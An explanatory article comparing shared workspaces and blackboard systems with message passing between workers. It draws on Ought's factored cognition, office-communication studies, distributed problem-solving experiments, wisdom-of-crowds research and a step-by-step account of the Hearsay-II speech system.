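# Blackboard systems and shared workspaces as an alternative to messages between workers

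## What a shared workspace is and what it is meant to replace

A shared workspace is a common record that several workers read and write while they do different parts of one task. The workers may be people or programs, including language-model agents, in which a language model chooses the program's next action. A worker that finds something useful adds it as an entry that the others can read, without choosing who will receive it. The main alternative is message passing, in which a worker addresses each message to particular others. Shared workspaces include wikis, shared documents and the blackboard systems that artificial intelligence researchers built in the 1970s and 1980s.

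Suppose that ten workers have to establish the cause of an industrial accident from a 100-page report, and each reads a different ten pages. They work in four rounds, and at the end of each round every worker writes one entry of 500 tokens, or about 375 words. (A token is the unit of text a language model processes, about three quarters of an English word.) In the first round, worker 3 learns from a maintenance note that the clock used for the control-room log ran an hour fast. Worker 7 is using times from that log to reconstruct the order of events. The log puts an alarm at 14:20, and another record, made with a correct clock, puts the closing of a valve at 13:50. Without the note, worker 7 will conclude that the alarm came half an hour after the valve closed, when it actually came half an hour before. When the pages were divided up, nobody knew that worker 7 would need information from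 worker 3's pages.

The fact can reach worker 7 through the parent, the worker that divided the report and handed out the parts. Worker 3 mentions the clock in its entry, and the parent reads that entry along with nine others, then includes a correction in its second-round instructions to worker 7. This is difficult for the parent because it has read neither set of pages and sees only summaries. A 375-word summary of ten pages may give the clock only half a sentence.

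Worker 3 could also send a message directly to worker 7, one of its siblings (the workers that received parts from the same parent). This bypasses the parent, but worker 3 has to choose the recipient without having seen pages 61 to 70. It could write to all nine siblings instead, but if every worker does that with every finding, their inboxes soon fill up and they can't easily tell which messages matter.

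With a common store, worker 3 writes the fact down once, without addressing it to anyone. Only worker 7 knows how much of its timeline depends on that log, so it is best placed to see why the entry matters, but it still has to come across the entry.

A popular argument for the store is that it needs fewer connections. Ten workers form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, each of which might need a channel, while a store needs only ten connections, one per worker. With 100 workers the figures are 4,950 and 100. This saving matters where somebody has to maintain each channel. STScI (2012) describes this problem in a system that processed telescope observations at the Space Telescope Science Institute. A controller process needed the destination of every message, and if a recipient failed, control of the entire system became ambiguous. Keeping and recovering control affected throughput as much as the volume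 of observations did. The engineers thought a blackboard would be worth imitating even if it only reduced these dependencies between processes.

Counting connections doesn't help much with the clock, though, because the route through the parent also has ten, so the count doesn't distinguish a store from an ordinary hierarchy. Connections also use few resources compared with reading. If every worker reads every sibling's entry, each takes in 9 × 500 = 4,500 tokens a round and the ten together take in 45,000, whether the entries arrive as messages or sit in a store. A store reduces this only if workers skip most of it, and then worker 7 may skip the entry about the clock. The design therefore has to settle which workers read which entries.

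### Why siblings usually work apart

Some methods of dividing work deliberately keep the workers separate. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes breaking a hard reasoning task into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought is a non-profit that studied whether people, and later machines, could solve difficult problems this way. In the version that Ought (2018) presented in a series of talks, each worker gets a question and a scratchpad and can answer the question or ask sub-questions. A different person answers each sub-question and may ask further ones, which produces a tree. Each person has a short time, for example 15 minutes, and receives information from other workspaces only through the question and the answers to sub-questions.

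The limiting case of such a tree is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", a thought experiment by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would with the machine's help. So the person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies without end. Christiano was interested in what a person would conclude given far more thinking time than anyone has.

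Ought isolated the workers so that no hidden state could build up, since anything that influences an answer has to pass through a recorded question or answer. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* adds a reason that concerns the worker's instructions. A worker in the tree only has to return whatever most helps its parent, the worker that asked. If its changes can affect distant parts of the tree without passing through the parent, it becomes less clear what the worker should do, for example whether worker 3 should write to help its parent or worker 7.

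Under these rules, information about the clock can travel only through the parent. Ought widened that route by letting its workers pass pointers, which are references to a longer text that the recipient can open or leave closed. The parent could therefore forward all of worker 3's notes to worker 7 without reading them, but it still has no reason to do so.

Factored cognition is compatible with a shared store. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, distinguishes a weak HCH, the bare tree of questions and answers, from a strong HCH, in which the copies can also message each other directly and read and write a shared external memory. Most people use "HCH" for the weak form, but by Zhu's account Christiano had come to use it for the strong one. Zhu brings in the shared memory to answer the objection that copies of a person who knows no calculus could never design a rocket. The copies'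 accumulated knowledge would have to be stored in the memory, with each copy doing a small piece of work on it. Zhu is unsure how this would work in detail.

Reading a store also takes time, and Ought's workers have only 15 minutes each. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 13 and a half minutes to read the nine siblings' entries from one round of the accident report, leaving about a minute and a half for the question.

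### What informal talk provides

People in offices face the same problem as worker 3, and they solve much of it by talking. *Evaluating Video as a Technology for Informal Communication* (Fish, Kraut and colleagues, 1992) defines formal communication as communication through channels that follow the organization's hierarchy, which is the route through the parent. Informal communication cuts across that hierarchy, through channels that the organization does not prescribe and usually does not record.

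*Informal Workplace Communication* (Whittaker, Frohlich and Daly-Jones, 1994) describes a recorded conversation at a commercial property firm. R., a surveyor, overheard a colleague, F., finish a phone call and asked how it had gone. F. mentioned an office building, which R. recognized because the firm already acted for the landlord there and R. had handled a rent review on it. After several minutes of talk, R. warned F. about acting for both sides. No one had assigned R. to check F.'s cases for conflicts, and F. had not known to ask.

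Whittaker and colleagues recorded two people, R. and a communications manager, for a week, and talk of this kind filled 31% of their working time. Of their 294 conversations, 93% were unscheduled, and the average length was under two minutes. The 31% is weak evidence about other offices, because the sample was tiny and the researchers picked people whose jobs centered on communication. The overheard call is more useful here than the percentage because it shows the mechanism.

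One can use this research to list what informal channels provide, and then check any store meant to replace them against that list.

1. Discovery of unforeseen dependencies. Someone picks up a fact that nobody thought to send them and sees that it matters, as R. did. This is what worker 7 needs first.
2. Quick clarification. Half of the conversations in the participants' own offices lasted less than 38 seconds. Such exchanges matter more than their length suggests. If worker 7 learns only that the clock was "an hour off", it may correct in the wrong direction, move the alarm to 15:20, and be two hours out where before it was one. A single question to worker 3 prevents that.
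3. Awareness of who is doing what. Fish and colleagues gave 23 interns and mentors at a research laboratory a desktop video system, and about a quarter of the calls that users started seem to have been for looking around, to see who was in or free. An earlier study by Kraut, Fish, Root and Chalfonte, which they cite, found that seeing one another helps people settle on a partner, a topic and a moment for a conversation.
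4. Candor. Many of the mentors checked on the status of work over the video link but met their interns in person to give feedback on performance. One of them wanted to be able to see and respond to subtle reactions. That is indirect evidence, since it concerns the richness of the channel and not whether anyone keeps a record. Still, it is easy to imagine worker 3 remarking to a sibling that it has only half understood the maintenance note, and leaving the remark out of an entry that the parent will read.
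5. Trust. Worker 7 has to decide whether to shift its whole timeline on another worker's word. Whittaker and colleagues cite questionnaire studies in which researchers were more likely to know and respect the work of colleagues who sat near them. More recently, Koch and Denner (2022), whose results Modarelli, in *At the Water Cooler*, summarizes, found that informal communication raised employees' commitment to their organization and their sense of being informed.

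A store could offer none of these, for instance if it were really a set of forms for reporting progress upward. *Coordination in Software Development* complains that most of the tools software companies used to coordinate large projects supported formal procedures, when the projects also needed informal communication.

Informal talk leaves no record for others to check. To study it, Whittaker and colleagues had to put a camera in each office and a radio microphone on each participant. Even a recording would be hard for an outsider to follow, because the speakers leave out most of the background they share. In three quarters of the conversations, the speakers began by assuming something they both already knew. Suppose that worker 3 misread the maintenance note and told worker 7 about it in passing. The final account of the accident would then have its events in the wrong order, and a reviewer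 checking the written work would find no trace of the reason. An entry in a store can carry its provenance, meaning who wrote it, when, and from which page or earlier entries. The reviewer could go from the corrected timeline to worker 3's entry, and from there to the page with the note. It is uncertain whether one store can have this property as well as the five on the checklist. Candor is most obviously at risk, since people tend to speak differently when they know that others will read what they said.

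### The blackboard and its descendants

The most fully worked-out shared workspace in computing is the blackboard system. It has a shared store of partial solutions (the blackboard), specialist programs called knowledge sources, and a scheduler that chooses which pending action runs next. Each knowledge source consists of an action and a condition for taking it. In *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving Using Many, Diverse, Cooperating Sources*, Erman and Lesser (1975) assumed that each knowledge source would be incomplete and would make errors. The sources cooperate only by creating, reading and changing elements on the blackboard, and a source becomes active when a pattern there matches a template it has specified. This partly solves the problem of reading. If worker 7 were a knowledge source with the condition "any entry about the control-room log", a program could check the entries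 for it, and worker 7 would read one entry instead of nine. However, someone has to write the condition beforehand, so it catches an unforeseen dependency only if the wording happens to be broad enough.

The name comes from a metaphor in which experts stand around a blackboard, watch what the others write, and add to it when they can. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) identifies the first such system as Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech developed between 1971 and 1976. Many other systems followed its organization. Wikis, which date from 1995, gave people a similar arrangement, with pages that any participant could edit and, in most later wikis, a history of every change. More recently, language-model agents have used the idea. In MetaGPT, a system from 2023, agents with different roles in software development post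 status updates, code and solutions to a central repository. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists nearly 70 systems dating from April 2023 to May 2025. It marks only six as using a blackboard, and five of those also pass messages.

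## Deciding whether workers should see each other's unfinished work

A shared store is worth building only if workers should see one another's results before the whole task is finished, and for some tasks they shouldn't. In 1981 Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, described two models of divided work that differ on this point.

In the first model, the designer divides the task so that each worker has enough data to solve its own part completely and correctly, with little or no contact with the others. Lesser and Corkill called this "completely accurate, nearly autonomous" work, and Lesser's *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* (1991) describes it as the conventional approach at the time. Adding up a year's receipts from ten shops is one such task. In the second model, "functionally accurate, cooperative" work, the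 workers start without everything they need. They exchange tentative partial results, some of them wrong, and use the ones they receive to correct their own. The work is called "functionally accurate" because the group reaches an acceptable answer even though some results along the way are false.

The first model has less overhead where it works. Lesser points out that exchanging results involves more than transmitting them, because the sender has to select and package them and the receiver has to fit them into what it already knows. A cooperating worker also has to keep rival interpretations open, remember what information each one rested on, and revise them when new information arrives.

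### A task with no clean cut

Lesser's example of a task that needs the second model is tracking aircraft by sound. Two programs, A and B, each receive data from an acoustic sensor, and the sensors cover overlapping regions. The sensors sometimes miss an aircraft, and echoes can produce a "ghost", a track where no aircraft is flying.

Suppose one aircraft crosses from A's region into B's between times 1 and 10. A detects it at times 1, 2 and 3, but A's sensor misses the aircraft at times 4 and 5. From time 4 to time 7, A picks up an echo instead. B detects the real aircraft from time 5 to time 10.

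Working alone, A joins the three real points to the four echo points and concludes that the whole track is a ghost, which is the most credible reading of its data. B has part of the real track, but too few points to be sure of it. Combining the two finished answers doesn't fix the mistake, because A has already counted the aircraft's first three positions as part of the ghost. If B sends its partial track while A is still working, A can suppose that its sensor missed the aircraft at times 4 and 5, and attach its own first three points to B's track. A can then explain its other four points as echoes of the aircraft B is following.

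Worker 7 in the accident investigation is in A's position. Its timeline is coherent, and nothing in its pages shows that the order is wrong. Telling workers to ask when something is missing wouldn't help, because worker 7 has no sign that anything is missing.

The exchange between A and B works because one partial result limits what the other can be. Aircraft don't stop suddenly or reverse in mid-air, so a track that leaves one region has to continue in the next. When the parts of a task don't constrain each other like this, another worker's tentative result is only another opinion and doesn't narrow the possible answers.

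### Two experiments on sharing partial results

Lesser and Erman (1980), in *Distributed Interpretation*, tried the cooperative model on Hearsay-II, the speech-understanding program. They ran three complete copies of the program as workers and gave each a continuous stretch of the recorded utterance. The copies exchanged high-level partial results, such as guesses at phrases, rather than sound data. By Lesser's later account, the three reached the same result as a single program with the whole recording, sent only a limited amount of information and ran slightly faster. They also coped with missing information when the experimenters made the communication channel unreliable.

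The workers received overlapping stretches of the speech data, so every word lay completely within at least one worker's data. Hearsay-II's program for verifying words could not match part of a word and would have needed a redesign to handle fragments. Each worker could therefore recognize words almost on its own, and the workers cooperated only to assemble the words into something larger. The experiment did not test the harder case, in which no single worker can complete even the smallest piece.

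Open exchange also caused some problems. In *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*, Corkill and Lesser (1984) report that a worker with noisy data, unable to find an accurate solution without help, often quickly produced an inaccurate one and sent it out. Workers with better data then spent their time on it. Lesser calls this distraction. Language-model agents can mislead one another too. A worker that had already solved its own portion well could not switch to a new problem, so it kept generating worse alternatives.

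Lesser traces these troubles to each copy treating incoming results exactly like its own. This also made the group robust, because no copy depended on receiving any particular result from the others. Distraction is therefore hard to remove without losing some of that robustness. It appeared with only three workers, and Corkill and Lesser expected coordination to be crucial in networks of tens or hundreds.

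The second experiment used people. In *Network Structures for Distributed Situation Assessment* (1980), Wesson, Hayes-Roth and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied how to organize a network of battlefield sensors. They built a game in which words and phrases moved across a 15-by-15 grid and players had to identify them as early as possible. Nine players each saw a patch of about six by six squares, which overlapped with the neighboring patches. Each player could send only a fixed number of messages in a given time.

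In one arrangement, the "anarchic committee", each of the nine could write to any or all of the others. In the other, a hierarchy, they could write only to three middle managers, who saw none of the board and reported to one player at the top. To allow for differences between puzzles, the researchers compared each group with an imaginary observer who saw the whole board without errors.

| | Anarchic committee | Hierarchy |
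|---|---|---|
| Players | 9 | 13 |
| Share of possible phrases identified | 83% | 62% |
| Average delay in reporting a phrase, compared with the imaginary observer | 1.2 rounds | 2.6 rounds |
| Average time to answer a message | about 1 minute | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Repeated messages | 7 | 21 |

The hierarchy also used about twice as many messages in total. Its middle managers were the bottleneck because players at the bottom could share raw data only through them. Relaying this data took up nearly all the managers' capacity and left little for combining it. A manager who didn't know the answer to a question had to ask someone else, wait, and remember who had wanted to know.

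These figures come from only four sessions, two per arrangement, each with a different puzzle. Two earlier sessions were practice. Wesson and colleagues call the trials informal and acknowledge that the puzzles or the players could account for the differences. They also say they don't think committees should replace existing hierarchies. The account of the bottleneck is more convincing than the percentages, because relaying information through somebody who can't see the board is bound to add messages and delay.

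Messages between siblings moved slowly through the hierarchy, so the RAND result is evidence against sending everything through the parent. It doesn't show what fully isolated players would have done. The Hearsay-II copies and the RAND players all sent messages instead of using a common store, so both studies help answer whether to share unfinished work, but not where to put it.

Wesson and colleagues later simulated a network of programs that used expectations to decide when to report. The network performed about as well as the human committee while sending far fewer messages. They then proposed a design in which each worker predicts what its neighbors believe and the neighbors report only surprises. In the accident investigation, worker 3 would report that the clock was an hour fast, but not that the control room kept a log, since everyone would expect that.

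### How far isolated workers can get

Ought's taxonomy starts with a worker who has 15 minutes and adds one mechanism at a time. It helps designers judge how much they can achieve before sibling workers need to see each other's work.

The first mechanism is iteration, in which a series of workers takes the same problem in turn and each starts from the previous one's partial answer. Write H(x, k, p) for what a worker returns when given the problem x, the number k of workers still to come, and the partial answer p. Three workers then produce

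H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))),

where the innermost worker goes first and starts with nothing. Each can leave notes for the next, an arrangement that Ought also tried in a relay experiment. The second mechanism, recursion, produces Ought's tree of sub-questions. Someone asked for 351 × 5,019 can ask one worker for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019, then add the answers. To stop the tree growing forever, each worker has a budget of calls and passes part of it down with each sub-question.

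Pointers, the references that a worker can forward unopened, let the tree handle material that no single worker could read, such as a list of a million items. Ought notes that recursion or iteration with pointers is computationally universal. The workers could act out a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each performing one step and seeing only the current position on the machine's tape. Isolated workers can therefore find any computable answer in principle, though doing so may be impractical. A parent could find the faulty clock by asking, for every time recorded in every document, whether anything elsewhere in the report casts doubt on it. Nobody would do this for a 100-page report unless they already suspected the clock.

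A worker can send follow-up messages to another worker it has already consulted. Each message returns a reply and a pointer to the consulted worker's new state. The old state stays available, so the questioner can return to it and ask something different. People can't be saved and restored like this, so Ought instead gives the same workspace to another person, who has to rely on what it contains. The parent could use a follow-up to ask whether the clock was fast or slow, but worker 7 could do so only if someone had given it the pointer to worker 3.

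### Why Ought avoids overwriting

Edits, the next mechanism in the taxonomy, let a worker replace part of a workspace instead of adding to it. Ought is wary of them, and its reason is the most serious objection to a shared store.

Programmers call a data structure functional if nothing changes it after it is created. An edit produces a new version and leaves the old one as it was. When all the data are functional, a worker can affect the rest of the tree only through the answer it returns, so the only instruction it needs is to help its parent.

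Suppose worker 3 can change a timeline that its siblings are using. To know whether a change is helpful, it would have to consider the needs of workers whose questions it has never seen. Worker 7 might reach different conclusions depending on whether it read the timeline before or after the change. The parent judges worker 3 by its answer, so it would see only part of what worker 3 did. A reviewer who gave worker 7's question to someone else might get a different result, and nothing in the question would explain why.

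A store that keeps every version removes some of these difficulties, because worker 7's entry can record which version of the timeline it used. The first difficulty remains, because even an entry that overwrites nothing changes what the siblings read, and so affects distant work without passing through the parent. A designer who opens a store therefore has to give workers a broader instruction, such as "write down whatever would help the investigation", and it will be harder to tell whether they have followed it. In a task that divides cleanly, opening the store has no benefit to make up for this loss.

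Ought's partial solution is to keep workspaces open. In simpler schemes, an answer is final once a worker sends it, and one bad answer can spoil every answer that depends on it. If 100 workers each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In a persistent workspace, the answer starts empty and successive workers make small improvements. When a worker changes an answer, the system marks the parent workspace as stale, meaning that someone has to look at it again. The system also marks a sub-question's workspace as stale when someone rewords the sub-question.

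Suppose that worker 3's first answer left out the clock and a later worker adds it. The parent's workspace becomes stale. Whoever reopens it may notice that the correction affects the timeline and reword worker 7's question, which makes worker 7's workspace stale in turn. Every change is recorded, but the correction reaches worker 7 only if the person in the parent's workspace makes the connection, which the parent was badly placed to do from the start. Stale marking updates only work that is already recorded as depending on a result. It also requires a procedure for choosing which stale workspace to reopen next, since each worker sees only one. In a blackboard system, the scheduler makes that choice.

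In the taxonomy, reflection is the closest thing to a shared store. It turns the whole tree of workspaces into data that a worker can have others inspect. If the data include the workspaces above, a worker that is unsure which unit its parent needs can find out from them instead of asking. Worker 7 could likewise have others search its siblings' notes for any mention of the control-room log. The objection to distant effects is much weaker here, because worker 7 could read its siblings' work but not change it. Ought is unsure how well workers who each see a small portion can reason about the whole.

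### What copying does to agreement

There is also a statistical reason for keeping workers apart. Suppose that three judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the second and third judges copy the first, the figure falls back to 80%. The same happens if only one of them copies the first, because those two judges always form a majority.

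Copying also makes agreement misleading. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time are unanimously right 51.2% of the time and unanimously wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is correct in 98.5% of cases. When two have copied the first, every verdict is unanimous and one in five is wrong. A parent that receives only the three answers can't tell whether a unanimous verdict came from independent judgments or from copying.

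Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, looked for something similar in people. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions about geography and crime, such as the population density of Switzerland. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds, participants saw either no information about the others' answers, the group's average, or every individual estimate, depending on the question.

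Their analysis uses an identity that holds for any set of estimates. If the estimates are x₁ to xₙ, their mean is c and the truth is θ, then

(c − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − c)².

The group's error equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the estimates. Lorenz and colleagues applied this to the logarithms of the estimates because a few guesses were enormous. The true population density was 184 people per square kilometer. The ordinary average of the first estimates was 2,644, while the geometric mean, which corresponds to averaging logarithms, was 132.

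Seeing others' answers strongly reduced diversity but did not significantly reduce the group's error. By the identity, the average individual error must then have fallen by about as much as diversity did, so individuals gained from looking while the group gained little or nothing. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and participants became more confident without the group becoming more accurate. This harmed anyone relying on the group, who would have seen confident answers clustered tightly around the wrong number.

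Later work disputes how general this is. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) modeled the process and found that stronger influence generally helps groups whose first average is far from the truth but harms groups that start out accurate. Becker and Brackbill report theory and experiments in which influence reliably improved group judgments in decentralized networks, where nobody has more influence than anyone else.

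*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that the effect of social influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed. When a few estimates are far too high, they dominate a plain average. Giving one member extra weight then tends to help, because that member probably didn't make one of the extreme guesses. When the first estimates are spread more evenly, unequal influence does harm. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses a network model to explain why some studies favor informal discussion and others favor exchanging numbers.

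These replies weaken the claim that influence generally makes a group's estimate worse, but agreement still loses value as evidence once people have seen each other's answers. A group can also get part of the benefit that Almaatouq and colleagues describe without any exchange, by taking a geometric mean or a median, which limits the effect of a few wild guesses.

Recording people's answers both before and after they see each other's can show who changed their answers least. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* reports results from using those people's estimates on four of the Zurich questions. The border between Switzerland and Italy is 734 kilometers long. The whole crowd's estimate was 302 kilometers, and the estimate from those who moved least was 714 in one version of the method. The gain was smaller for the number of assaults in Switzerland in 2006,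 where the crowd's estimate was 60% too low and the other was 33% too low. The people who moved least seem to have known more here, but four questions are few, and the same may not hold elsewhere.

In all this research the participants answer the same question, but the ten workers on the accident report have different pages. No number of independent judgments about worker 7's pages will reveal that the clock was wrong. Isolation also doesn't guarantee independent errors. If three workers separately consult the faulty log, all three will conclude that the alarm came after the valve closed, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

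### Choosing for a particular task

A designer can test whether the parts are separable before choosing either model. The designer gives a few of the parts to two workers each, one with only the material for that part and one with access to everything. If their answers match, the workers don't need to see each other's unfinished work. Listing every person named in the accident report would probably pass, because each worker can list the names in its own ten pages and the parent can merge the lists. Reconstructing the order of events fails, because a worker with only worker 7's pages would put the valve and the alarm in the wrong order.

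Where the cut fails, it matters whether recipients can check what they receive. Worker 7 can trace the entry about the clock to the maintenance note and check whether moving the log's times back an hour makes them match other records. It has no comparable way to check a sibling's early theory that the operator was careless, and the theory is more likely to distract it, as the noisy copy of Hearsay-II distracted the others. This favors sharing findings of fact early and holding back theories about the cause.

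The decision also depends on whether anyone will treat agreement among workers as evidence. If the parent wants three opinions on the cause, all three workers should have the corrected timeline, and each should commit to an answer before seeing the other two. The store can then release the answers together and keep the first versions alongside any revisions.

The four rounds of the investigation therefore combine sealed and open entries. In the first round, the ten workers read their own pages without seeing each other's entries. Everyone can read the factual entries from the start of the second round, but the three opinions on the cause stay sealed until all of them are in, during the fourth. Worker 7 therefore learns about the clock one round late and has to redo its first timeline. If that delay were a problem, the designer could release worker 3's entry as soon as it was written and still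 keep the opinions sealed.

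## Structuring the store and choosing who acts next

A designer who lets workers see unfinished results must still decide how to arrange the entries in the store and which worker should act on them next. Hearsay-II is a good system for studying both choices because its builders at Carnegie Mellon University published a complete run on one spoken sentence, measured how much the order of work mattered, and described what had gone wrong.

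Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. In speech, uncertainty about individual words quickly multiplies the possible readings of a sentence. A listener who can't tell "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", has four possible readings of "tell Bob rings". With two candidates for each word, a seven-word sentence would have 2⁷ = 128 readings. Hearsay-II typically had about 20 wrong candidates competing with each right one.

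### Levels, ratings and rival entries

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a blackboard with five main levels. The lowest level contains segments, which are brief stretches of sound, each with scores for 98 possible speech sounds. The levels above it contain syllables, words, word sequences and phrases, in that order. A word sequence is a run of words in which the permitted language allows each neighboring pair. It becomes a phrase only after a parser, a program that applies the full grammar, accepts the whole run.

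Each entry, which the team called a hypothesis, has a label, a start and end time, and a credibility rating. In the run described below, the word entry "Feigenbaum" covers the sound from 0.72 to 1.50 seconds and has a rating of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Links connect an entry to the entries that suggested it, so a reader can trace a phrase back to its words and then towards the sounds.

The level and the times work as an address. A program extending a phrase that ends at 0.49 seconds needs to look only at words on the blackboard that begin near that point. This is one way to limit how much each program has to read in a shared store without requiring anyone to summarize.

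Two entries at the same level compete if they cover overlapping stretches of time, because the speaker can't have said both. Hearsay-II kept both because there is often no way to tell whether a word is right when a program adds it, and the deciding evidence may come later from the other end of the sentence. Keeping competing entries also saves work. A program that pursues one reading at a time has to undo its steps at every dead end, and it may repeat some of them later. On a blackboard, several competing phrases can use the same word entry.

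Erman and Lesser (1978), in *Hearsay-II*, count this saving among the clear benefits of the design. They also report that in the final version, completed in September 1976, programs never deleted an entry or revised its rating, but added a different entry instead. A phrase that led nowhere was marked as such. This addresses part of Ought's worry about edits.

### From a new entry to the next action

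In Hearsay-II, the condition and the action of a knowledge source are both ordinary programs. Suppose that one knowledge source has just added a syllable. The system then goes through these steps:

1. A monitor compares the change with a list of the kinds of change that each knowledge source has declared relevant. The program that proposes words has declared new syllables, so the monitor puts its condition in a queue.
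2. When the condition's turn comes, it examines the blackboard around the new syllable and determines whether there is anything for the action to work on.
3. If there is, the action joins the queue. Attached to it are the entries that satisfied the condition and a short description of the change that the action will probably make, such as "new words between these two times".
4. The scheduler calculates a priority for everything in the queue and runs the item with the highest one. If that item is an action, it changes the blackboard, and the monitor starts again.

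Because of the declarations, the knowledge sources don't have to constantly search the whole blackboard. They also don't call each other by name, so whoever wrote the syllable program didn't need to know that a word program existed. The team wrote about 40 knowledge sources in three years and could insert or remove one fairly easily.

More than 200 tasks were often waiting, so their priorities mattered a lot. Before running an action, the scheduler estimated its usefulness from how credible the underlying entries were, how much of the sentence they covered, and how they compared with the best rivals in the same stretch. It also tracked how much work the system had done since the current best entries appeared, and lowered its estimate of them if no program had built them into something larger. When rivals had similar ratings, their extensions got similar priorities and ran close together,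 which postponed the choice until there was more evidence.

All this took less processing than one might expect. The monitor's checks made changing the blackboard take 12 times as much processing as reading it, but the programs read it 29 times as often as they changed it, and the checks took up only about 4% of a run. Maintaining the queue and calculating priorities took another 5 to 7%. Erman and Lesser consider the overhead acceptable when each action itself runs for at least a tenth of a second on the machines of the time. With smaller actions, too much of the processing would go into choosing what to run next.

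### One question, step by step

The speaker asks, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which takes 2.25 seconds. The first few programs turn the sound into segments, the segments into syllables and the syllables into words. The blackboard then has 90 candidate words, of which four are right: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". "Any" and "Feigenbaum" are missing.

Another program combines candidates into four starting points: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85), and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). The parser accepts all four as possible fragments, but only the first two are correct.

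The scheduler begins with "are". A prediction program lists the 292 words that the grammar allows next, and a verification program compares each with the sound and rejects 277. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy" scores highest at 85, and "any" scores 65. The blackboard now holds "are Reddy", rated 91, and the correct phrase, "are any", rated 86. A store that kept only the highest-rated reading of each stretch of sound would have lost the correct beginning at this point.

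The scheduler leaves both phrases alone for now and looks at the others. "Eight" fails. For "and Feldman", the grammar allows 100 preceding words, and the best match with the sound is "Feigenbaum", rated 80. "Reddy" has a higher rating, but the scheduler also gives weight to length and "Feigenbaum" is much longer, so work continues at the end of the sentence. The next few steps produce four rival phrases: "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", rated 84, and the same phrase with "about", "cite" or "not" in place of "by", each rated 83. All four use the same entry for the last three words, so the system had to work out that entry only once.

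The prediction program then proposes ten words that could come before "by Feigenbaum and Feldman". One of them is "any", which is already on the blackboard from the work on the beginning of the sentence. The program that joins words to phrases adds "any" to the phrase and finds that it is also the last word of "are any". It merges the two phrases into a complete sentence with a rating of 85.

This merger is close to what the accident investigation needs. Work on the beginning of the sentence left a result that turned out to matter for the end, and no program had to specify in advance what would use it. Such mergers happened in about half of the runs with this grammar, and about 80% of the merged phrases were correct.

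The first complete sentence may not be the best one, so the search continues. A stopping program drops several dozen entries that could not lead to anything better, and the scheduler spends about ten more steps on the rest. The search gets as far as "are Reddy cited by" before it stalls. The system then accepts the complete sentence and translates it into a database command that narrows an earlier list of papers to those by the two authors.

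The system added "any" and "Feigenbaum" to the store only because a phrase next to each one prompted a search for it. The bottom-up stage found about 75% of the words people spoke. If its misses were independent, it would find all six words of a sentence like this one only 0.75⁶ = 18% of the time, so the system had to use results at the higher levels to guide a second search of the lower ones.

### What the order of work was worth

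Erman and colleagues call this way of working opportunistic, because the system applies its most promising methods to its best data, wherever those data are in the sentence. They report two experiments that tested whether it helped.

The first experiment compared the scheduler with a system that set no priorities and repeatedly ran every condition, then every action those conditions had produced. That system got 48% of sentences wrong, counting a sentence as wrong if any word differed from what the speaker had said. With the scheduler, the figure was 29%, and processing took less than half the time. Both systems used the same knowledge sources, so the improvement came from choosing what to do next.

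The second experiment compared two ways of starting the search. Starting from the best word sequences anywhere in the sentence gave an error rate of 33%, while starting from single words at the beginning and moving right gave 53%. On the sentences that both methods recognized, starting from the best sequences took 70% as much processing time. The team used different vocabularies, grammars and versions of the program in the two experiments, so the results are useful mainly for comparisons within each experiment.

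Two competing speech projects, at the research firms BBN and SRI, found instead that some forms of left-to-right search did better. Erman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the starting points. BBN and SRI started from the best single words, while Hearsay-II started from sequences of several words, whose ratings were much more reliable. Hearsay-II also did worse when it started from single words in the middle of a sentence. Starting with the most promising entry therefore helps only if the ratings are reliable enough to identify it, and the 20-point gap in the second experiment reflects better starting points as well as the freedom to start anywhere.

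### Where opportunism did harm

Earlier versions of Hearsay-II worked opportunistically at every level. As soon as a promising syllable appeared, programs began to build words on it, while other parts of the sentence were still only segments. Erman and colleagues found this "ineffective and harmful". The ratings were too unreliable for it. Even at the word level, the correct word ranked on average only about 4.5th among the candidates for its stretch of sound, so a scheduler that chose the top-rated candidate would usually pick a wrong one and spend time building on it.

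In the final version, the lower levels therefore ran in a fixed order. The system finished all the segments, then the syllables, then the first set of words, and only then began to choose what to do next. When the ratings are this poor, the system has to look at nearly everything anyway, so setting priorities just adds work.

Ratings of word sequences are more reliable because the words can be checked against each other. The grammar allows only 1.7% of ordered word pairs from the vocabulary, so it usually rules out two wrong words that happen to be neighbors. A pair that the grammar allows must also fit together in time. A single word can't be checked this way, so even a rating of 85 is weak evidence by comparison.

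Erman and Lesser add that even with good ratings, opportunism is worth the trouble only if examining each alternative takes a lot of work or there are very many alternatives. If a worker can check every candidate in a minute, it should check them all.

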